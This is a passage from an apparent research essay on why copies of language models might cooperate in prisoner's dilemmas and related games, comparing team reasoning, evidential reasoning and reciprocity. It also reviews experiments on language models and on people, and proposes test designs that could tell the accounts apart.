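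Similarity also resolves the circular reasoning in Hi-Lo, which altruism could not do. If both players are picking Lo, a player who switches to Hi gets 2b on average instead of 1. Once b is above one half, both picking Lo is no longer an equilibrium, while both picking Hi always is. In the stag hunt described earlier, two hare hunters get 7 each, and one who switches to stag gets 9b on average, so both hunting hare stops being an equilibrium only when b is above seven ninths.

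With more players, each of the others joins the switch independently with probability b. In the three-player public goods game, a contributor gives up 1 point and gets back half a point from its own contribution and half a point from each other player's contribution. Its expected return is 0.5(1 + 2b), which exceeds 1 point when b is above one half. At b = 0.5 there is only a 25% chance that *both* of the others contribute, but this doesn't affect the threshold because the pot pays out for each contribution. As the number of players grows, the threshold rises towards two thirds if each contribution still grows by half.

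Kundu and colleagues prove that the players' payoff at a similarity equilibrium falls short of the payoff from the best common strategy by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range, where n is the number of players. At b = 0.9 that fraction is 10% for two players but 65% for eleven, so the guarantee is weak in a large group even when each pair of players is highly similar.

A similarity equilibrium may also fail to exist. Kundu and colleagues give an example with three actions that beat each other as in rock-paper-scissors, except that matching pays both players 1. Winning pays 2 and losing pays −2. If both players are choosing the same action, a player who switches to the one that beats it gets 2 − b on average, which is more than 1 unless b is 1. Randomising doesn't help, because it makes the players match less often, so each would prefer to settle on one action in the hope that the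 other settles on it too. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and the lack of a similar guarantee for similarity equilibria is a real weakness.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, had reached cooperation between similar programs by a different route. Each player submits a program, and each program receives a noisy measurement of how different the two programs are before it chooses. In a simple case, each player submits a threshold, and the program cooperates if the measured difference is at most that threshold. The measurement equals the true difference between the two thresholds plus a random number between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, both programs always cooperate. If one player submits 0.9 instead, that player's program defects 20% of the time, but the measured difference also rises, so the other program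 defects 10% of the time. On the standard matrix, the player gains 0.2 points from the first effect and loses 0.2 from the second, and so gains nothing overall. This works even for a causal reasoner, because changing the submitted program causes the other program to behave differently. Two instances that start playing without submitting programs have no such influence over each other.

### Agents that are unsure of their own procedure

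Meulemans and colleagues derive an agent's estimate of b from its uncertainty about itself. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates the probabilities of hypotheses about its environment as it makes observations, but those hypotheses don't cover its own way of deciding. An *embedded* agent's hypotheses describe whole worlds, including its own decision procedure and everyone else's. The agent doesn't know for certain which procedure it is running, so it can learn from its own actions. If it cooperates, it can rule out the worlds in which it defects, which include many of the worlds in which its copy defects.

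In their main example, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the points from the current round, not about later rewards or punishments, so reciprocity can't explain what they do. Each agent starts with a probability α that the other is an identical copy, and otherwise assumes that the other is a random draw from the same pool of programs. In the first round, the chance that the other cooperates is higher by exactly α if the agent itself cooperates than if it defects. So α serves as b, and on the standard matrix the agents cooperate immediately if α is above one half.

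If α is lower, they begin by defecting. They are in fact copies, so they defect together, and each round in which they match makes it more likely that they are copies. Let m be the chance that a program drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The probability that the other is a copy has by then risen from α to

α / (α + (1 − α)m)

and the agents switch to cooperation once this is above one half. Say α is 0.2. When m has fallen to 0.5, the probability is one third and they still defect. When m has fallen to 0.2, it is about 0.56, so they cooperate, and they continue to do so in every later round. Oddly, what brings them to cooperate is a long run of mutual defection. If the pool contains too many programs that always defect, m never gets low enough and they go on defecting forever.

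The outcome depends heavily on α. Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because simpler hypotheses deserve more weight, and describing a world with two identical agents takes about half as much information as describing one with two different agents. That is a reasonable starting point for an idealised agent that knows nothing, but an agent with some evidence about where its opponent comes from should give that evidence more weight than description length.

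The theory requires the agent to keep some doubt about what it will do. If the agent is certain that it will cooperate, it gives defecting a probability of zero, so the probability of the copy's move given that the agent defects is undefined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by starting with a small doubt and letting it shrink. Suppose the agent believes that both will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both will defect with probability ε. However small ε is, the agent expects the copy to defect if it does, so it cooperates, and so does its copy.

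Neither agent then ever defects, so they never test their beliefs about how the other would respond. Their experience would fit equally well with a belief that assigns probability ε to the agent defecting while its copy still cooperates. An agent with that belief would defect at once, since it would expect 3 points. So a record of perfect cooperation can't show that the belief sustaining it is true. Meulemans and colleagues address this with what they call an *embedded equilibrium*, in which the possible worlds and their probabilities are fixed in advance and are common knowledge among the players. The players use them to judge what would happen if they acted differently.

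They chose the evidential formula partly because it fits how current models work. A language model learns to predict what comes next given everything so far, including its own earlier words, so it learns conditional probabilities. If copies in its training data tended to act alike, the model will predict that its copy is more likely to cooperate after the words "I cooperate". Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, apply the theory to language model agents, which on their account infer whether a partner is similar and then treat their own deliberation as evidence about the partner. But a model could be able to predict a copy from its own choice without choosing on that basis.

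### The causal objection

Many philosophers think the evidential formula is the wrong guide to action. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, uses "V-rationality" for the kind of rationality that recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, and sides with those who take both. Their argument also applies to copies. Two instances work out their answers separately and no signal passes between them, so neither choice can influence the other, though the two may be correlated. Whatever the other instance chooses, cooperating earns an instance one point less than defecting would.

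Evidential theorists usually reply by asking why, if causal reasoners are so rational, pairs of them get 1 point each while pairs of evidential reasoners get 2 each. Lewis's paper takes its title from this reply. He answered, for Newcomb's problem, that people who take both boxes never had a choice between taking the million and leaving it, because the money was already either there or not when they chose. Likewise, an instance whose copy defects could never have got 2 points, and it did better by defecting for 1 point than by cooperating for 0.

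For exact copies, the evidential theorist has a further reply. According to the dominance argument, each instance could get 3 points by defecting against a cooperator. Two exact copies with the same input can never produce that outcome, so the evidential theorist sees no reason to count it in the calculation. The causal theorist will say that it fairly describes what *would* happen if this one instance acted differently and everything else stayed the same.

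Kundu and colleagues point to a helpful way to frame the disagreement, which is to treat a pair of exact copies as one absent-minded player who makes the same decision twice and, the second time, can't remember the first. When thinking about a change of plan, an evidential reasoner considers changing both moves, while a causal reasoner considers changing only the current one. The payoffs don't determine which change to consider, which may be why the debate has lasted so long.

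The two sides agree that a developer should train a model to cooperate with its copies if it will meet them, because the developer's choice causes both moves. A causal theorist would still call each individual act of cooperation a mistake. These judgments are consistent because training a model and choosing a single move are different decisions with different effects.

We can also explain what models do without settling who is right, because a model can cooperate with its copy for evidential reasons even if those reasons are bad. Kundu and colleagues offer their equilibrium as a description of behaviour and leave open whether an ideal agent should follow it.

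### When the reason for a choice is already known

Another objection is that the evidential formula, even if correct, does not favour cooperation. It comes from a medical example in which smoking is harmless, but a certain gene causes both lung disease and a craving to smoke. Smokers are more likely to have the gene, so smoking is a bad sign. But a person who notices the craving already has that evidence, and smoking adds nothing to it. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the craving, or "tickle". Evidential theorists welcomed it because it meant they did not have to advise people against smoking in this example. In the twin dilemma, however, it may undermine the evidential case for cooperating. If two copies act alike because they share an inclination, an instance that already knows its own inclination may learn nothing more about the copy from its own act.

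This matters in practice for language models because their answers are sampled randomly. Suppose a prompt leads a model to cooperate with probability 0.95, and two instances draw their answers independently. They will agree in about 90% of games. But for an instance given the 0.95 figure, the probability that its copy cooperates is 0.95 whatever the instance itself draws. So p and q are equal despite the frequent agreement, and defection is the better choice under the evidential formula.

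By contrast, if an instance doesn't know its own leaning, its choice is evidence of what its copy will do. Suppose it thinks that the prompt gives both of them the same chance of cooperating, which is equally likely to be 90% or 10%. The chance that its copy cooperates is then 82% if it cooperates itself and 18% if it defects. The gap of 0.64 makes cooperating the better choice, even though this pair agrees less often than the previous one. This is why Meulemans and colleagues need agents that are uncertain about their own procedure.

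The best reply is that a deliberating agent can't fully know its inclination beforehand. If it notices that it is leaning towards cooperation and takes this as a reason to defect, an exact copy will do the same. The inclination was only a step on the way to the choice, and the two copies still match at the next step. I think this reply works for exact copies without any randomness, because they run the same computation all the way to the answer.

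It works less well for ordinary instances, whose outputs can diverge at any token. When an instance writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning is evidence about its copy, which started from the same weights and perhaps the same prompt. Most of this evidence is available before the instance gives its final answer. The measured rate of agreement between copies is therefore a poor estimate of b. An experimenter would also need to know how much one instance's choice still reveals about the other's after accounting for their shared tendencies.

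## Reciprocity, or cooperating because there will be another round

Players often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again, and a player who defects today can expect the other to defect tomorrow. This explanation is simpler than group agency or correlated choices. Each player can be entirely selfish and reason causally, since a player's move now affects the other's later moves. The explanation also applies equally to strangers and copies. An agent that buys from the same supplier every week has a reason to deal fairly, whichever model the supplier uses.

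### How a future makes cooperation pay

Suppose two players play the standard matrix repeatedly, and after each round the game continues with probability δ. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. A player using *Grim* cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

Against Grim, a player who always cooperates gets 2 points a round. A player who defects gets 3 points once and at most 1 point a round after that. Adding up the expected points, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

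2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half. At δ = 0.8, for example, cooperating is worth 10 points and defecting 7. At δ = 0.25, cooperating is worth about 2.7 and defecting 3.3. A future of modest length is enough, because a game with δ at one half lasts only two rounds on average.

Tit-for-tat has the same threshold on this matrix, but it lets a player who has defected restore cooperation by cooperating again. However, one accidental defection can lead two tit-for-tat players to take turns defecting.

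Altruism, similarity and reciprocity all have the same threshold, which is what a player gives up by cooperating divided by what the other player gains. A player who cooperates more when the other player gains more could therefore be an altruist, an evidential reasoner or a reciprocator.

Even above the threshold, cooperation is not guaranteed. The best reply to a player who always defects is to always defect, so permanent mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player chooses between Grim and always defecting. Two Grim players get 10 points each, and two defectors get 5 each. If a Grim player meets a defector, the Grim player gets 4 and the defector gets 7. These payoffs make the choice a stag hunt, in which Grim is better if the other player is more than 25% likely to choose it. A selfish player therefore needs a reason to expect cooperation, which team reasoning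 or similarity could provide.

### When the players know which round is the last

If both players know that the game has exactly ten rounds, they have no reason to cooperate in the tenth, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. And if both will defect in the tenth round, cooperating in the ninth can't bring any reward either. The same argument applies to the eighth round and so on back to the first. Game theorists call this *backward induction*, and it is why they usually let chance decide when a repeated game ends.

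Defecting in the last round is best for a selfish player whatever it believes about the other. The argument for defecting in earlier rounds assumes that each player expects the other to follow the same argument. Against a player certain to use tit-for-tat, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth earns 21 points, while defecting throughout earns 12. So a selfish player who thinks the other might reciprocate can have good reason to cooperate until near the end.

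How we should interpret players' cooperation therefore depends on what they know about when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models cooperated in 89% to 95% of rounds in a repeated dilemma. Its first version compared this with the prediction, from backward induction, that players always defect. The corrected version drops the comparison because nobody had told the models when the game would end.

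### Reputation

Two players who will never meet again can still have a selfish reason to cooperate if future partners will see a record of what they did. This is called *indirect reciprocity*. A player who refuses to cooperate with a known cheat will look like a cheat itself unless the record also shows whom it was facing. Tewolde and colleagues prove that full cooperation can be an equilibrium when records include this information and further rounds are likely enough.

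### People cooperate more when the game may continue

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) had 390 students play prisoner's dilemmas for money. In half of the sessions, a die roll after each round decided whether the game continued, with a probability of zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, the students knew that each game would last one, two or four rounds, which matched the average lengths in the dice sessions. No two students played each other in more than one game.

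After the first three games, in which students were still learning, they cooperated 9% of the time when the game could not continue, 27% when the chance of another round was one half, and 37% when it was three quarters. The length of the games can't explain this, because in the fourth round 35% cooperated if the die might still extend the game, but only 11% did if they knew it was the last round.

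Dal Bó also used two payoff matrices with slightly different thresholds, about 0.54 and 0.45. With a continuation probability of one half, cooperation can be an equilibrium only on the second. Both students in a pair cooperated in 3% of rounds on the first matrix and 19% on the second. This is good evidence that the prospect of future rounds drove their behaviour, although most students still defected.

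In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, each person played between 23 and 77 repeated games. Cooperation faded with experience when it could not be an equilibrium, and even when it could be, experienced players often failed to cooperate. We would expect this if repetition turns the game into a stag hunt.

### Language models in repeated games

In early experiments, some models punished defection harshly. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) paired GPT-4 with a program that defected once and then always cooperated. GPT-4 never cooperated again in the ten-round game unless it was told that the other player might make mistakes. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reported tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. Google's models exploited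 cooperative opponents, OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this lowered their scores considerably, and Anthropic's Claude was the quickest to forgive.

The most useful comparison for our question is how the same models play one-off and repeated games. Tewolde and colleagues tested models on four social dilemmas, both as one-off games and with rule changes that make cooperation rational. The scores below are averages over the four games, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

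| Change to the game | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Same partner in every round, continuation probability 0.8 | 0.59 |
| New partner in every round, who can see the player's recent record | 0.32 |
| New partner in every round, who can also see the records of earlier partners | 0.23 |
| A mediator who can play on the players' behalf | 0.70 |
| Contracts that make payments depend on actions | 0.80 |

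Mediators and contracts work even when there won't be another round. A mediator can promise to cooperate on the players' behalf only if they all hand over their decisions. On the standard matrix, a contract could make a lone defector transfer 2 points to the other player. The defector would then get 1 point instead of 3, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did.

Repetition raised the score from 0.07 to 0.59, which strongly suggests that these models respond to the prospect of future rounds. The score rose to 0.99 when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which users moved to better-performing models. Reputation can also support cooperation in theory, but it worked much less well. Oddly, models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated with someone else than with partners who had no record.

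Changing the continuation probability between 0.7 and 0.9 made little difference to play in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The theory allows cooperation throughout this range because every value is above one half. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) tested values from 0.99 down to 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less as the expected game got shorter, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not respond to the change.

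Pal and colleagues inferred each model's strategy by asking it what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round. When given no goal beyond the points, all five models always cooperated after mutual cooperation, and four always defected after the other player exploited them. GPT-4o's answers matched Grim. Claude's matched Forgiver, which defects for one round after being exploited and cooperates again after mutual defection. A player who always defects against Forgiver alternates between 3 and 1 points on the standard matrix. This averages 2, the same as steady cooperation, but the 3 comes first, so the defector comes out ahead if the game might end after any round.

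Some of their other results don't look like self-interested reciprocity. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect almost always, though cooperation can earn more in a repeated game. Tewolde and colleagues gave a similar instruction and still saw a lot of cooperation. Reasoning may explain the difference, since Pal and colleagues allowed only a one-letter answer while most of Tewolde and colleagues' models could reason first, but the models and prompts also differed. In games of exactly ten rounds, every model except GPT-5 cooperated to the end, even though defecting in the last round would have earned an extra point without risking retaliation.

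Newer models differ in the same way. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds against scripted partners. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners, who rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection, but only 18% of the time with extortionate ones, who cooperated just enough to keep the other player trying. In the last round with a generous partner, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice varied.

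*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in games whose length the models knew. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, though some of its opponents were programs designed to defect. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games through round nine and never in round ten, as a selfish player with a reciprocating partner should. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 models as permanent retaliators because they almost never cooperated right after a defection. But a tit-for-tat player wouldn't either, so to tell the two apart, we need to see what a model does once its opponent cooperates again.

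A player can reciprocate only if it knows what happened before. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how many past rounds agents running the same model could see, using seven models and four games. The agents played up to 500 rounds, with a continuation probability of 0.99. In 18 of the 28 model-game combinations, cooperation fell as the visible history grew. Agents in these combinations tended to defect when they saw no history and cooperated most when they saw about two to five rounds. With GPT-OSS-20B in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fell from 92% with two visible rounds to 21% with eighty. Replacing the history with an invented record of cooperation restored much of the lost cooperation, so the agents were reacting to the record's content and not merely its length. Running the same model was not enough to produce cooperation in these games.

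### One-off games and the habits of repeated life

Reciprocity gives a selfish player no reason to cooperate in a single anonymous game, because there is no next round and no future partner will see what the player did. If two instances understand this and still cooperate, something other than reciprocity must explain it.

Reciprocity might still explain why some models cooperated in a known last round. They learned from text by people who mostly deal with each other repeatedly, so they may cooperate out of habit. Dal Bó suggests something similar about people, who rarely face a clearly defined last meeting and may have trouble adapting their everyday strategies to one. In the one-off games of the dice sessions, cooperation fell from 26% in the first game to 5% in the tenth as the students learned. A new instance of a model has no earlier games to learn from, so a habit in its weights could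 last.

However, a general habit should affect play against everyone. Recent models nearly always defect in one-off dilemmas when they know nothing about the other player, so habit alone can't explain why they would cooperate more after learning that it is a copy. A suspicion that the game will secretly continue or that somebody is watching can't explain it either, since a model could suspect the same when playing a stranger. This comparison requires one-off games, because in a repeated game, such as 20 rounds of a public goods game against named copies, reciprocity could account for some of the cooperation.

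A narrower version of the reply is harder to dismiss. Models may have learned to cooperate with whoever resembles them, because people deal repeatedly with family, neighbours and colleagues. If so, they should treat a copy better than a stranger whose choices correlate just as closely with their own. Za, Panos and Čuhel found no such difference, which counts against such a habit and in favour of evidential reasoning.

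## Where the three accounts predict different choices

If two copies cooperate on the standard matrix, changing the payoffs to see when they stop gives only limited evidence of why they cooperated, because evidential reasoning and reciprocity predict similar responses to payoff changes.

### What a change of payoffs can separate

Game theorists write T for what a lone defector gets, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. On the standard matrix these are 3, 2, 1 and 0. As we have seen, similarity b and the continuation probability δ must reach the same level before cooperation pays. In this notation, that level is

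(T − R)/(T − P)

Making cooperation more valuable to the other player lowers both thresholds by the same amount, so it can't tell the two accounts apart.

S doesn't appear in the formula, and lowering it doesn't help tell the two accounts apart, because it makes both kinds of player more cautious. With S at −2, an evidential reasoner who expects its copy to defect unless the copy follows its choice needs b above 75% to cooperate, instead of 50%. A player in a repeated game with δ at 0.8, unsure whether the other player uses Grim or always defects, needs to think Grim is more than 50% likely, instead of 25%.

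The two thresholds differ in some games with more than two actions. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. If not, the cheaper seller earns 2 more than the lower price and the other earns 2 less than it. Both earn 5 by naming 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6. If its copy drops to 4 too, each earns 4, so an evidential reasoner stays at 5 only if the similarity b is at least one half. In a repeated game, the other seller can respond by naming 2 from then on. This larger loss makes staying at 5 worthwhile once the continuation probability δ reaches one quarter. If b and δ were both 40%, only repeated play could therefore keep the price at 5.

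Team reasoning and evidential reasoning are hard to separate for a different reason. Among exact copies, an evidential reasoner chooses the common strategy that is best for the group, while a team reasoner chooses the best of all combinations of actions. The two accounts therefore predict the same choice whenever the best combination has everyone doing the same thing, as in the prisoner's dilemma, Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the public goods game.

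The three accounts can predict different choices when the best combination of actions requires the players to act differently. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) points out that team reasoning can justify such combinations, while "Kantian" reasoning, in which players choose the action they would want everyone to take, cannot. For example, Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning: Theory and Evidence*, take the standard matrix and raise the row player's payoff for defecting alone from 3 to 5. The highest average payoff is then 2.5, which the pair gets when the row player defects and the column player cooperates and gets nothing.

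This game gives a different pattern for each kind of reasoner:

- A pair of selfish causal reasoners both defect.
- A pair of evidential reasoners who expect to match both cooperate.
- A pair of team reasoners who maximise the average split, with the row player defecting and the column player cooperating.

An experimenter would need to run instances in both positions, since the row player's defection alone looks like selfishness. The test also fails to detect team reasoners who aim at mutual advantage, because they still rank cooperation by both players as the best outcome.

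### Six situations

The next table uses the standard matrix again but varies the situation. In this table, the team reasoner maximises the average payoff and identifies with any player who shares its goal. The evidential reasoner and the reciprocator each care only about their own points.

| Situation | Team reasoning | Evidential reasoning | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies with a shared goal, likely to play again | Cooperates, because that is best for the pair | Cooperates, because its copy will too | Can cooperate, because the other can retaliate |
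| The same copies, one anonymous round | Cooperates, for the same reason | Cooperates, for the same reason | Defects, because nobody can retaliate |
| One round, after seeing the copy's move | Cooperates, which raises the average either way | Defects, because its choice is no longer news | Defects |
| One round, a teammate whose choice is unconnected | Cooperates, which raises the average either way | Defects, because its choice reveals nothing | Defects |
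| One round, a copy working for a rival | Defects, because the copy is not on its team | Cooperates, because the copy reasons as it does | Defects |
| One round, a teammate who is 20% similar | Cooperates, because similarity doesn't affect what is best for the pair | Defects, because 20% is below the threshold | Defects |

Removing future interaction changes only the last column, so it is the simplest way to rule out reciprocity as an explanation. The other changes distinguish between the remaining two accounts.

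If an instance sees its copy cooperate before choosing, it gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating, and it can't learn anything more about the copy from its own choice. A team reasoner still cooperates, because it prefers an average of 2 points between the two instances to one of 1.5. It also cooperates if it sees the copy defect, because it prefers an average of 1.5 to one of 1.

The second case is more informative. A model with a habit of tit-for-tat would also return cooperation, and so would a team reasoner of Sugden's kind, which now has the assurance it needs. Neither would cooperate with a known defector. An evidential agent that settled on a rule before learning who moves first might choose to answer cooperation with cooperation, since two copies with that rule can get 2 points each. The table's prediction instead uses the ordinary evidential formula, which takes into account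 everything the instance knows when it moves.

**An unconnected teammate.** *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) shows how to give a player a teammate whose choice is unconnected to their own. In one treatment, a computer picked at random for one person in each pair, who still received the resulting payoff. The other player's choice therefore affected a real partner but couldn't be evidence of what the computer would pick. On the standard matrix, an instance with such a partner has an expected payoff of 1 point if it cooperates, with a pair average of 1.75, and 2 points if it defects, with a pair average of 1.25.

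A random device can't identify with a team, so Sugden's reasoner would defect here. A less extreme version would use a different model that has the same goal and does its own reasoning, and would include evidence that its choices aren't correlated with the first model's.

**A copy with an opposed goal.** The two copies could work for different companies, each trying to earn points only for its own. Their reasoning should still be closely connected if their instructions mirror each other. But the goals must not be completely opposed. If each copy wanted to beat the other by as many points as possible, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be worth 0, and cooperating alone would be worth −3. An evidential reasoner would then gain nothing by cooperating, even with an exact copy.

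**Low similarity with a shared goal.** Suppose a teammate goes along with an instance's choice 20% of the time and otherwise defects.

| The instance's choice | Its own expected points | The pair's expected average |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.6 |
| Defect | 1 | 1 |

The evidential reasoner would lose 0.6 points by cooperating, so it defects. The team reasoner cooperates because doing so raises the average by 0.6 points. Both differences stay the same if the teammate otherwise cooperates.

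The predictions depend on the payoff matrix. If a lone cooperator gets −2, the average payoff from cooperating falls to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and a team reasoner who thinks its teammate will usually defect also defects.

### Crossing a shared goal with correlated reasoning

The clearest test varies two things independently in a single round: whether the players share a goal, and whether their reasoning is correlated. Reciprocity predicts defection throughout. The other two accounts predict the following:

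| | Correlated reasoning | Uncorrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared goal** | Team and evidential reasoners cooperate | Only team reasoners cooperate |
| **No shared goal** | Only evidential reasoners cooperate | Neither cooperates |

Cooperation that depends on the row favours team reasoning, and cooperation that depends on the column favours evidential reasoning. A model might also cooperate only in the top left cell, which would fit Sugden's theory, with similarity as the model's assurance that the other player will do its part.

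Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Za and colleagues compared copies with correlated strangers, and that comparison does not depend on whether the two players share a goal. Kundu and colleagues varied similarity from 0% to 100% while telling both agents that they were "independently trying to maximize" their own points, which corresponds to the bottom row.

Long and Teplica came closer to varying both factors in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025). They gave models "collective", "neutral" or "selfish" instructions and varied whether a model believed it was playing against itself. However, their games were repeated, so reciprocity could have affected the results. In one of their studies, every copy in a game also received the same instructions. Sharing a collective prompt gives two copies a common aim, but it also makes their reasoning more alike. To vary one factor at a time, an experimenter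 would have to keep the prompts equally similar in both rows.

It is hard to give two instances a shared goal without also changing the game. Suppose both work for one user, who receives their combined points. On the standard matrix, cooperating adds a point to the total whatever the other instance does. An instance serving this user should therefore cooperate by dominance, without needing team reasoning or any belief about its teammate.

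The harsher matrix, with S at −2, removes this shortcut. The total is 4 if both instances cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating helps the user only if the other instance cooperates too. This makes the problem like Hi-Lo, which a common aim alone doesn't solve, although an instance could still cooperate based on a crude guess about its teammate.

Bardsley and Ule tested a game, proposed by the economist Herbert Gintis, that also distinguishes team reasoning from crude guesses about what the other player will do. Two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each player wins that number. If they don't, each loses the larger of the two. A player who expects the other to pick at random should choose 2 or 3, because a high number means a larger loss if the numbers don't match. The best joint plan is for both to choose 10.

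This game could also measure how much weight an instance puts on similarity. Suppose the other player matches the instance's choice with probability b, the similarity, and otherwise picks at random. An evidential reasoner then does best by choosing 5 when b is 20%, and by choosing 10 only once b reaches about 41%. A team reasoner who is sure that the other player is on the team picks 10 whatever b is. Both players always receive the same payoff, so an altruist has no reason to play differently from an egoist. But a team reasoner who doubts that the other player is team-reasoning would also choose a lower number, so the prompt would have to make the shared plan credible while keeping the similarity low.

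### Confounds

*Altruism* is the hardest alternative to distinguish from team reasoning. An instance that cares enough about everyone would cooperate in all four cells on the standard matrix, which is easy to recognise. But one that cares only about its teammates would make the same choices as a team reasoner. The harsher matrix helps because even an instance that values the other's points as much as its own does better by defecting against a defector.

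Researchers disagree about how much such tests can show. Most, including Karpus and Gold, hold that team reasoning is more than a change in how players value the outcomes. *Cooperation, fairness and team reasoning* argues that it can be seen as one particular change of this kind, although many others lead to actions that team reasoning rules out. If so, an experiment can reject specific kinds of altruism but not every possible kind. I think that is enough, provided the experimenter specifies the alternatives beforehand.

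The same discipline should apply to the team's goal. Karpus and Gold note that any test of team reasoning also tests whether the situation prompts it and whether the experimenter has correctly guessed what the team wants. *Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* shows that a theorist can construct a team goal to justify any outcome that can't be improved for one person without making another worse off.

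Telling an instance to maximise its own points reduces the risk that altruism explains its choice, but it also specifies whose points matter. An instance that would otherwise have treated the pair as "us" may obey and reason as an individual. Experiments with this instruction can therefore provide good evidence of evidential reasoning but are poorly suited to detecting team reasoning. Without the instruction, the points have no clear value to the model, and its choice may depend on whatever values it learned in training. It would be best to run every condition with and without the instruction.

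*Recognising a famous game* could lead a model to repeat a textbook answer. Affonso suggests that models do similarly well in strategic games because they absorbed formal and logical content during training. Such content could favour either choice, since the training text probably includes both the standard argument for defecting and Hofstadter's argument for cooperating with someone who reasons as you do. Renaming the actions may not stop a model from recognising the game, because when Kundu and colleagues gave models only a ranking of the outcomes, the models usually filled in the standard payoffs themselves. Less familiar games, such as the number game or the lopsided dilemma, reduce this risk.

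Researchers can easily introduce *wording that suggests the answer* by accident. Kundu and colleagues' prompt introduces the similarity score with "Here is the twist", which hints that the score should change the decision. They called the other player "your opponent" in their first draft and "the other agent" in the final version. The change may matter, because Colman and Gold report that psychologists in 1968 were already using "partner" and "opponent" to change people's motives in such games. Some models also cooperated less when Kundu and colleagues expressed the same score as a difference instead of a similarity.

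Even the size of the payoffs can affect a model's choices. Multiplying every payoff by the same amount leaves all the thresholds unchanged, yet *More at Stake* (2026) found that it could reverse the effect of telling a model to be selfish or cooperative. An experimenter can check for some of these effects by replacing the similarity score with an irrelevant fact about the other player.

Telling an instance that it faces a copy also tells it that it faces an AI. To separate these two pieces of information, *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) compares how models play against humans, other AIs and AIs like themselves in a game where players try to guess two thirds of the average guess. A model might defect against a copy because it believes that all AIs follow standard game theory, or cooperate because it believes that AIs are generally cooperative. In both cases it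 would be relying on a stereotype about AIs, not using its own reasoning as evidence of what the copy will do. Experimenters should therefore compare a copy with another AI whose reasoning is unrelated to the model's own, not with a human stranger.

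## What human experiments show

Economists and psychologists have tried several of these designs on people. Most of their experiments test team reasoning against *cognitive hierarchy* theory, which explains coordination as the result of crude guesses about the other player. This rival theory is important because it accounts for many apparent successes of team reasoning without assuming that players think of themselves as a team.

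Cognitive hierarchy theory is meant to describe people who don't think very far ahead. It sorts players by how many steps ahead they think. A level-0 player picks at random. A level-1 player assumes that everyone else picks at random and chooses the best reply to that. A level-2 player chooses the best reply to a mixture of level-0 and level-1 players, and so on. (In the related level-k theory, each level replies only to the one directly below it.) In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player takes the shortcut that Colman and Gold call a fallacy and picks Hi, and players at higher levels pick Hi too.

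Hi-Lo can't distinguish between the two theories because both predict that nearly everyone will pick Hi. Experimenters need games in which the best joint plan is a poor reply to a partner who chooses at random.

### Giving up a pound for the pair

*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments with the same 81 people, mostly undergraduates. In the first, the players read four short stories and chose among five options after each. Every option assigned some money to the player and some to an anonymous partner in the room, and each person received what they gave themselves plus what their partner gave them. One option was best for the pair and another for the player alone.

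In a story about raising money for charity, the option that was best for the pair gave £5 to the player and £6 to the partner. The selfish option gave £6 to the player and £4 to the partner. If both players chose the option that was best for the pair, each got £11. If both chose the selfish option, each got £10. If they chose differently, the selfish player got £12 and the other got £9. These are the payoffs in the standard matrix with 9 added to each.

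The next table compares the two options in all four stories. The threshold is the similarity above which an evidential reasoner prefers the option that is best for the pair.

| Story | Player gives up | Partner gains | Threshold | Chose best for the pair | Chose best for self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity collection | £1 | £2 | 50% | 59% | 35% |
| Campaign against a crop trial | £2 | £3 | 67% | 49% | 36% |
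| Prize draw | £1 | £4 | 25% | 23% | 54% |
| Online poker | £1 | £3 | 33% | 22% | 59% |

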